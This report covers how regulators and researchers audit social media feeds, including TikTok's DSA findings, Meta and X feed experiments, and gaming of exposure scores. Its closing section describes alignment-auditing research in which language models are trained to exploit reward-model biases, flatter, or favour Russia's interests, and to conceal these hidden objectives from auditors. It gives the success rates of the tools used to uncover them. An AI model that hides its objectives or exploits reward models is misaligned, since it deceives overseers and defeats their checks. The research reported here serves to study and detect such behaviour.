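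TikTok therefore used public trust as a launch metric for a safety tool. An auditor who tested the tool in the app would have seen the prompt appear after an hour and concluded that it worked as described. Only the internal documents showed that the tool made little difference and that TikTok did not plan to judge it by whether it reduced use.

TikTok replied that the complaint picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. That objection is reasonable for the managers' remarks, because Kentucky's lawyers chose the excerpts to win a case and a colleague may have disagreed in the next message. It is less persuasive for the measurement, which TikTok could answer by publishing a later test in which the tool had a larger effect.

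In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission also judged time-management tools of this kind ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. That could explain why use fell by only a minute and a half. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform.

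The Kentucky excerpts are weaker evidence of how TikTok ranks videos. Nearly every platform wants people to return each day, and a company with that goal could still rank videos by survey answers if it thought satisfied users came back more often.

### A safeguard that TikTok withheld from some users

TikTok has since settled lawsuits in the United States, and settlements usually end a case before lawyers present evidence at trial. It settled with Alabama, and Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* mentions a $400 million settlement of a US case about children's privacy. European officials said the Alabama agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as their own case.

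*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on another internal document, a TikTok review of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from this group a design change intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide, was in the group. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok.

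The fact that he was in the group does not prove that the change would have saved him, but it does raise an ethical question about withholding a safeguard from children to measure its effect. If TikTok assigned users to the group at random, it could have tested the safeguard directly by comparing how often users in the group and other users saw long runs of similar videos. Those figures would be far better evidence for the lower rating in its 2025 risk assessment than a count of removed videos. An auditor who knew about the control group could have asked for them.

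### What the Commission found in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings on the "rabbit hole effect", in which a feed responds to someone's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image among the subjects where this can be harmful. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed the risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

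Two of the findings concern safeguards that TikTok had described publicly. The first is that dispersion does not sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the second is that tapping "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's choice to see less of something. Officials told reporters that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

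Unlike a yearly auditor, the Commission does not depend on TikTok to hire it again. Martin reports that the Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including diet videos from trends such as "what I eat in a day". An official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

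That is a reasonable position for the question the Commission had to answer. A regulator can watch what a feed shows and find out whether it keeps showing sad videos to someone who has asked for fewer. The claim about weights goes further, and it is harder to interpret than it looks because viewing time is measured in seconds, while a tap either happens or does not, so their weights are in different units.

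Suppose a feed scores each video by the seconds it expects a user to watch, minus 150 times the chance that the user taps "not interested". The feed expects 30 seconds of viewing and a 10% chance of a tap for a sad video, and 12 seconds and a 1% chance for a cooking video:

$$\text{sad} = 30 - 150 \times 0.10 = 15 \qquad \text{cooking} = 12 - 150 \times 0.01 = 10.5$$

The sad video ranks first, although a tap has 150 times the weight of a second of viewing. As with X's weights on likes and reports, the size of a weight does not show which signal decides the order.

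Under the same formula, the button could work for a while and then stop. If the user taps "not interested" on a sad video, the system might raise its estimate of another tap from 10% to 15%. The next sad video then scores 7.5 and the cooking video wins. If the user later lets a few sad videos play without tapping, the estimate may drift down again, and once it falls below 13% the sad videos return to the top. Nobody outside TikTok and the Commission knows whether the real system works like this. But the example shows that a button can fail even if nobody programmed it to expire, which is why an auditor should test the button weeks after using it. KPMG had been unable to confirm that TikTok's controls worked properly throughout its audit period.

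The findings remain preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. It could then fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes a company spokesperson who called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented how the platform works. The quoted statement does not identify which findings the company considers wrong. TikTok might be able to show, for example, that the Commission's test accounts behaved unlike real users, or that the button's effect lasts longer than officials said.

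Outsiders can't judge that dispute yet because the Commission has kept its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The public therefore has to rely on officials' descriptions of the tests. TikTok has a right to see the evidence against it, which would make it harder for the Commission to keep the methods secret from the company most likely to game them.

### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

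The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. In February it had also asked for changes to the app's basic design, such as disabling infinite scroll and adding effective breaks. A third set of preliminary findings, in July, concerned the safety of minors' accounts.

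An auditor with access to the live system could check whether TikTok had stopped using viewing time. The auditor would have to examine the prediction models as well as the scoring formula, because a model that predicts likes could still take a person's viewing history as an input. The Commission's wording appears to cover both uses. The auditor would also need to look for substitutes, such as whether someone finished a video, which contain much of the same information.

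The change could have drawbacks for users. A feed without viewing time would have little information about someone who never taps anything, and explicit controls help only the people who use them. 24 Chasa's *Еврокомисията обвини TikTok, че алгоритъмът му действа пристрастяващо на потребителите*, a Bulgarian report relaying Politico, cites a Commission official who said that just 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalised recommendations. Almost everyone may prefer the personalised feed, or hardly anyone may know about the alternative. Either way, a regulator should not expect most users to protect themselves by changing a setting.

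The change also would not affect the metrics TikTok uses to decide which versions of the feed to launch. If TikTok always kept the version that held people's attention longer, the feed could still become very good at keeping people watching. To prevent this, the Commission would have to examine the experiment reports as well as the ranking system.

The KIDS Act, an EU law the Commission proposed in September 2026, would leave platforms even more room. It would forbid them from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. But a platform that gave survey answers 1% of the weight and engagement 99% would not be relying solely on engagement. The rule would need to set a minimum share for other signals, or require a particular result, before an auditor could use it to reject such a feed.

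Isola argues that effectiveness should be judged by how often and for how long a feed serves people harmful runs of similar videos. A regulator could test this with pairs of accounts that behave identically for a week, after which one in each pair taps "not interested" on sad videos. Both accounts then watch their feeds in the same way. If the accounts that tapped still see nearly as many sad videos a month later, the button has failed, whatever the weights are. The test would have to include real users' established accounts as well as new ones.

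The regulator could then set a numerical limit, but TikTok would have a reason to improve the number by the cheapest available means.

### How a platform could game an exposure score

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study a simple form of this problem. An auditor uses an automated detector to score every item from 0 to 1, with higher scores for items that look more harmful. The platform passes if the average score across everything it recommends is no higher than a published limit.

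The weakness is that one item can exist in several versions. The same video might appear with the caption "My extreme diet" or "My week in food". If the detector relies partly on captions, the second version gets a lower score although the video is just as harmful. A platform can then pass the audit by switching to the lower-scoring version. It could do the same with thumbnails, automatic summaries or near-duplicate posts.

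Burnat and Davidson's main example has four harmless items, with scores from 0.05 to 0.14, and three harmful ones. Each harmful item has an original version and an altered one that the detector largely misses.

| Harmful item | Original version | Altered version | Both versions after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

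Suppose the limit is 0.20. A platform that recommends only the altered version of the first item has an average score of 0.15, so it passes even though everything it shows is harmful.

The repair is to group all versions of an item and give every version the highest score that any of them received. The altered version of the first item now scores 0.95, so switching versions makes no difference. To get below the limit, the platform has to show fewer harmful items.

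The repair also allows the auditor to calculate a guaranteed ceiling on harmful exposure. If every harmful version scores at least 0.85, then a feed in which half the recommendations were harmful would have an average of at least 0.425. More generally, the average is at least 0.85 times the harmful share, so

$$\text{harmful share} \leq \frac{\text{limit}}{\text{lowest score of any harmful version}} = \frac{0.20}{0.85} \approx 0.235$$

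A platform that passes can therefore make at most 23.5% of its recommendations harmful, however it chooses among the versions. Under the original scoring, the lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 200%, which is meaningless because no feed can be more than 100% harmful.

The ceiling is a worst case. If the platform in the example chooses the passing mix that brings it the most engagement, 7.4% of its recommendations are harmful. This share is below the ceiling because the harmless items also have small scores, which use up part of the limit. Under the original scoring, the same platform would show only harmful items.

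An auditor could instead give every version its group's average score. This would also stop a platform from gaining by switching versions, but the guaranteed ceiling would be 42.1%, and the platform in the example would show 14.6% harmful items. Averaging would also lower the score of a version that the detector correctly identified as dangerous. Burnat and Davidson prove that taking the highest score is the smallest change that treats all versions alike without lowering any version's score.

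### What the repair needs in practice

The example is synthetic. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, the repair cut the average harmful share from 100% to 11.6%. Burnat and Davidson did not test a live platform, and they state that their results do not show that the method is ready for DSA audits. They also built the catalogues so that the detector recognised at least one version of every harmful item. If the highest score in some harmful group were only 0.05, the ceiling would be 400%, so the auditor would have to exclude that group from the guarantee or find a better detector.

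The groups must also be right, because if an auditor labels a group harmless when one of its versions is harmful, a platform could show that version to everyone. A low average error rate does not prevent this, since the platform can favour the mislabelled versions. If the auditor could show that each version had at most an 18% chance of a wrong label, and the detector gave every harmful group a score of at least 0.90, the ceiling on expected harmful exposure would rise from about 22% to about 40%. Checking every version takes human judgement, and a platform might lobby for groupings that suit it. The study also does not cover new versions that fall outside the published rules, attacks on the detector or sampling errors.

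The score also treats each item as either harmful or harmless, but in TikTok's case the Commission deliberately chose videos that can seem harmless on their own. An average also doesn't show how videos were distributed among viewers. Suppose ten people each watch 50 videos, and a tenth of all those videos are about sadness. Each person may have seen five such videos, or one person may have seen 50 in a row while the others saw none. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second is a rabbit hole.

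A limit for TikTok would therefore have to apply to each person's sequence of videos, for example by capping how many of any 50 can share a theme. Its effect would still depend on how TikTok grouped the videos. If TikTok classed sad videos under loneliness, heartbreak and grief, 15 in a row could count as five of each and pass a cap of ten. An auditor could prevent this by publishing a list of themes that count as one, just as Burnat and Davidson would publish which versions belong together.

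The Commission has chosen secrecy to stop platforms from gaming its tests, while Burnat and Davidson want a public test that remains reliable when a platform tries to game it. A regulator could combine the two by publishing a limit, so that TikTok knew what it had to achieve and outsiders could dispute the groups, while keeping secret which accounts it would check and when. TikTok would then have to meet the limit for everyone.

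## Experiments on live feeds: Facebook and Instagram in 2020, Twitter in 2023

The Commission tested TikTok by looking at what its feed showed. An experiment on real users can also measure how a feed affects them. Researchers give similar people different feeds, then compare how they behave, what they believe and whether they wanted the posts they saw. In 2020 a group of academics ran such experiments on Facebook and Instagram with Meta's help. Others have since studied Twitter, now X, without involving the company.

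### Three months without the ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the effect of removing the ranking from people's feeds. In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American users' feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the ranked feed. Because assignment was random, a clear difference between the groups afterwards is good evidence that the feed caused it.

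Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed spent far less time on both platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. On Facebook, the share of content from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed, while exposure to uncivil content was almost half as high. The chronological feed also contained slightly less content from both politically like-minded sources (48.1% instead of 53.7%) and opposing ones (18.7% instead of 20.7%).

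The participants answered five surveys. The two groups did not differ significantly in how polarised they were, in what they knew about the election, or in whether they said they had voted.

Three months may be too short to change such things. The participants' friends also still had the ranked feed, so they were passing on posts that the ranking had already selected. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially when the outcome concerns a whole society. For example, if ranking rewards angry posts and politicians learn to write them, both groups will see angrier posts from politicians. The experiment would then find no difference between the groups, even though the ranking had changed what everyone saw.

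### Who held the data

Meta paid for the project, but the outside academics took no money from the company. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the agreement, under which the academics chose the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, infeasible or a threat to privacy. The academic lead authors had final say over the content of the papers.

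The outside researchers did not have the raw data, because they would have had to become temporary Meta employees to get it, and they refused. They could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but they could not load the data onto their own computers and explore it.

The project appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison as an observer, and he attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he called the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". In his written commentary, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, he concluded that this kind of independence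 "is not independent at all".

Wagner acknowledges that some of his evidence is ambiguous. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

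Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first and told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. Many of the first headlines reported that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. In Wagner's view, Meta's Nick Clegg then claimed more than the papers showed.

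Meta also would not let some of the academics invent new interventions, and this restriction mattered more for learning what Facebook's ranking was set to do. The studies could compare the ranking with cruder alternatives, such as switching it off, removing reshared posts or showing people less from like-minded sources, but not with a new ranking that had different priorities. Meta may have been within its rights, since new ranking code would have needed engineers and the agreement let it refuse infeasible designs.

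### Sixty-three changes to the ordinary feed

A comparison with the ordinary feed is informative only if that feed is working as usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that in late 2020 it was not. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

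Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news articles and found that the untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (equivalently, 69% higher in the chronological feed). The researchers concluded that a considerable part of this gap may have come from the temporary changes.

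The 24% drop can't simply be subtracted from the 41% difference, because it applies only to the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the entire drop, and only in the ranked feed, and if the two datasets are comparable, the untrustworthy share in Facebook's usual ranked feed would have been about 32% lower than in the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The usual ranking would still have reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the paper reported.

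The comparison is rough because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets using an independent service, while the experiment counted any post by a user with two or more reports against them. Bagchi and colleagues also mention that a surge of election misinformation might have affected their estimate, and the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of Facebook feeds on average, which would put the chronological feed at roughly 4.4%.

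Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had compared the ordinary feed with another ranking system. Bagchi's objection concerns the ordinary feed itself. In September 2024 the editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, wrote about the dispute in an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). One of them said no correction was warranted but "there's an election coming up, and we care about people citing this paper", according to a press report copied in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. Both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

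That reply answers a suspicion that Meta shaped the findings, but not the objection, because researchers can have full control of a paper and still compare the wrong thing. Guess and colleagues registered their plan in advance so that readers could check they kept to it, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could therefore improve its algorithm while outsiders were studying it and change it back afterwards. They do not claim that Meta did this, and the election is enough to explain the timing.

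### What Twitter's feed selected in February 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Twitter that did not need the company's permission. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey site. Each participant installed a browser extension that opened their Twitter homepage, hid it from view and copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's public data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

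Participants then saw all the tweets, usually about twenty, in random order. For each one they said what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how they felt about each side after reading it.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is how far a typical answer about the chronological tweets was from the average answer.

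| Answer | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The author is angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| I feel angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| I want to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). GPT-4 labelled the same tweets separately, with broadly similar results for partisanship, hostility and the tweet authors' emotions.

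Participants therefore wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. Yet Twitter's own tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

The ranked feed made people feel more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness. The researchers had registered a prediction that it would make people happier and less angry, and they were wrong about the anger. Platforms choose between ranking systems partly by testing which one keeps users coming back, and the researchers had assumed that pleasant feelings would do that. Someone who correctly guesses the metric a company uses to decide what to launch can therefore still be wrong about how the feed will affect people.

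The study covers one moment for each person, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The comparison also changes more than the ranking, because the chronological list contained only posts from accounts a person followed, while Twitter's ranked feed could also include posts from accounts they did not follow. Some of the extra anger may have come from which posts were eligible for the feed rather than from how the system scored them.

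### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed from the twenty or so tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

The tweets in this selection expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those chosen by Twitter's ranking. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that fall came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents hardly changed.

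Giving people what they ask for may therefore produce a feed that confirms what they already believe. Milli and colleagues suggest that this may partly result from the small pool of tweets. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of them, and people might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side.

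Nobody actually used either feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have spent less time on Twitter or posted differently.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiment took ranking away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. Without X's cooperation, the researchers paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

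About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Of these, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

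Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any political attitude. A shortage of participants does not explain this result, because the group that started on the ranked feed was about three times as large as the group that started without ranking.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there. This would help explain why removing Facebook's ranking had not changed participants' politics. A survey taken three months after someone turns a ranking off can't detect what the ranking did to them in earlier years. Some of the asymmetry may also come from unmeasured differences between people who had chosen the chronological tab and other users, such as how much they like to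 be in control.

The researchers also copied the first 100 posts from both tabs for several hundred people. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organisations 58% less common.

Without X's help, the researchers had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned tab, and about 85% said they had, most or all of the time. Working independently removed the need for the company's permission, but X could still have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone, which is the problem Bagchi and colleagues found in Meta's study.

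### Feeds that researchers ordered themselves

Two newer experiments come closer to what Meta had refused to allow. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), a browser extension reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. It reduced some participants' exposure to posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and increased other participants' exposure. Participants became less hostile to the other party when they saw less of this content and more hostile when they saw more. Because the researchers changed only how much of this content people saw and left the rest of X's system alone, they can attribute the change in attitudes to it with some confidence.

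People with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier account of this work as finding no fall in liking and sharing. Both could be true if people saw fewer posts but liked the same proportion of them. A company that judged ranking changes by time spent would have had a reason to reject this one, even if it did not want to make users angry.

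Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers built all of the feeds. Participants received a feed designed to maximise predicted engagement, a chronological feed, or a "diversified" feed that lowered the rank of very frequent posters and of posts likely to be toxic, and raised posts likely to start a constructive conversation. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, the diversified feed reduced participants' exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, used the social network Bluesky.

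The researchers set each feed's objective themselves, so nobody has to infer it. They set the diversified feed to reduce toxicity. Any extra toxicity in the engagement feed was a side effect, because they set that feed to maximise something else. However, they changed several things at once in the diversified feed, so the overall result does not show which changes caused it.

### Telling an aim from a side effect

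Outsiders can see the effects of a commercial platform's ranking system, but they did not write its objective. In 2020, Facebook's ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed and almost twice as much uncivil content. If every effect reflected an objective, Facebook would have been trying both to protect its users from misinformation and to increase incivility. There is good evidence for part of the first conclusion, since Facebook designed the emergency changes to reduce misinformation. But investigators and journalists uncovered that purpose, and the experiment alone could not have shown it.

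Changing a single ranking weight would help to separate the two. Suppose post B from the earlier example is an angry political post with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply, and post A is a calm one with chances of 0.10 and 0.01. A like is worth 1. One platform scores posts only on likes and replies. Another secretly adds 0.08 to the score of every angry post.

| Weight on replies | Likes and replies only | With a secret bonus for anger |
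|---|---|---|
| 27 | A 0.37, B 0.58 | A 0.37, B 0.66 |
| 1 | A 0.11, B 0.06 | A 0.11, B 0.14 |

Both platforms put the angry post first when a reply counts as much as 27 likes, as it did in the weights Twitter published a month after Milli's study. Comparing either platform's feed with a chronological one would show extra anger. If an auditor lowers the reply weight to 1 and changes nothing else, the calm post moves to the top on the first platform but not on the second. This test shows whether the extra anger depended on the reply weight.

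If the angry post stayed on top, that would not prove there was a secret bonus, because angry posts might also attract likes, or the system might favour them when it gathers candidates. The auditor would have to vary those parts as well. None of the experiments on Facebook, Twitter or X varied a single ranking weight, so Milli's results are consistent with both platforms in the table. The published code makes the first platform far more likely, because it has weights for replies and none for anger.

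The same difficulty affects the finding that people did not want the political tweets Twitter chose. It is evidence that the ranking failed to give people what they say they want, but a platform that tried to do this and predicted it badly could have produced the same result. Bad predictions would not be surprising, given how little survey data platforms have. An auditor could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the ranking formula included a prediction of survey answers, and how much weight it had.

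X's tilt towards conservative posts is harder to explain. If an auditor found that X ranked conservative posts above liberal posts with the same predicted engagement, something other than engagement would have to be responsible. Outsiders can't test this properly with public counts of likes, because some posts have more likes only because X showed them to more people. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed, and some of that gap came from this extra exposure. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. That is some evidence against the idea that Elon Musk, who bought the company in 2022, created the tilt, but it does not show whether he has kept it on purpose.

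Even a perfect experiment on the weights would not show why a company chose them. Twitter's managers could have set a high weight on replies because they wanted conversation, or because they knew that arguments keep people on the site. The formula would be the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to look at which changes the company tested and which it kept.

To find out whether a company was pursuing time spent or anger, an auditor should look for tests of ranking changes in which one rose and the other fell. In most tests the two might rise or fall together, and the auditor could learn little from the company's decision about which one it cared about. If the company kept changes that raised time spent and lowered anger, and rejected changes that did the reverse, it was pursuing time spent, and the anger was a side effect. If it kept changes that made people angrier even though they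 spent less time on the site, that would be strong evidence that it wanted the anger.

Facebook has at times given up some protection from harm to preserve usage or growth. For example, it chose a weaker "bad for the world" model to keep people opening the app. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* reports that Facebook also withdrew some of its emergency changes to groups after an internal study found a steep trade-off between reducing harm and letting groups grow. These decisions don't show that Facebook wanted the harm, but it knew about the harm when it made them, so calling the harm a "side effect" should not imply that it was accidental.

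A regulator may not need to decide whether an effect was intended, because the DSA's duties on systemic risk apply whatever a feed's purpose. A well-run experiment can establish that a feed creates such a risk. The feed's aim matters when a company has made a claim about it, or when someone needs to predict what the system will do next.

An auditor with inside access could run the test on the reply weight without changing what any user sees. The platform would take 1,000 recorded feed requests, rank the same candidate posts again with the reply weight lowered, and let the auditor count how many angry posts moved out of the top ten. This would take little computation, but it would show only the immediate change in which posts users were offered, not whether users would have closed the app sooner or whether people who write angry posts to get replies would have started writing something else.

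## Tests with a planted objective: can auditors find it?

Nobody outside a company can check an auditor's conclusion about what a real feed optimises for, because nobody outside knows the right answer. When FTI and BDO reached different results on X, there was no known answer to compare them with. AI researchers have created tests with a known answer, which they call auditing games. They train a language model to pursue an objective they have chosen and not to disclose it, then see whether auditors who don't know the objective can work it out.

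### Three teams out of four

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the best-known auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They planted the objective of exploiting errors in a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training so that training can favour the kinds that score well. Like the weights in a feed, a reward model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. A language model with this objective would write whatever scored highly, whether or not it helped the user.

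Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They followed the same three stages of training:

- They trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for answers that end with a film recommendation.
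- They showed it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the one that exploited more of the biases. (Marks and colleagues had used example answers and reinforcement learning here.)
- They had another AI model try to extract the secret, and trained the model to prefer replies that kept it hidden.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but had not practised exploiting them. It began to exploit those five more often too. This is good evidence that the researchers had planted a general objective and not just a list of habits, because an objective should also guide the model in cases it has not practised.

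*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams of human auditors, and three found the objective. This shows that auditors could find it, but four teams are too few to show which tools they needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that a team also can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to take the same test many times from the same starting point.

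An agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine activity inside the network. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used this game while developing them.

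Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. Both depend on access that an ordinary user does not have. The training data was especially revealing because it included documents describing the biases in plain English. Searching it was a little like reading the memos that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook. The interpretability audit by Marks and colleagues also drew on these documents, because they had trained their main tool, a sparse autoencoder, partly on them. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to become active for certain kinds of text.

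Sheshadri and colleagues tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained without the documents, on the rebuilt model. They found a feature that became active when the model added decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, which suggests a common mechanism behind these habits. But they already knew what to look for and were unsure whether the feature, which also responded to chemistry, would have helped a team that did not.

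Asking the model about its objective worked only before the third stage of training. After that, questioning in the replication almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it or could write the opening words of the model's reply. Indirect methods worked better for Marks and colleagues. When they had their model continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. When they had it write the user's next message, 1.2% did. At the 1.2% rate, an auditor who drew 100 independent samples would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one useful hint, but would still have to recognise it. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model.

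### Fifty-six models and many kinds of access

One hidden objective is a small sample, so *AuditBench* contains 56 models with hidden behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on documents describing it, and in others by training them on example conversations. They then trained the models not to disclose their behaviours, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger method for the rest.

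An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, which always included a chat window. The table shows how often it succeeded with the chat window alone and with one extra tool.

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | Control over the input format | 58.0% |
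| Many prompts for the model to write the user's messages | Control over the input format | 53.2% |
| Many opening words for the model's replies | Control over the input format | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the network's activity towards "honest" answers | Inside of the network | 22.3% |

The agent submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right. An auditor of a feed delivers one opinion, and nine false accusations would be serious, so the 58% success rate overstates how useful such an audit would be.

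Access to the inside of the network gave only limited help. The three best tools did not need it, although they needed more control than a chat window gives. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, the five tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse.

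More evidence could also mislead the agent. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. Someone who sees extra anger in a feed could make a similar mistake by reporting that the platform optimises for anger.

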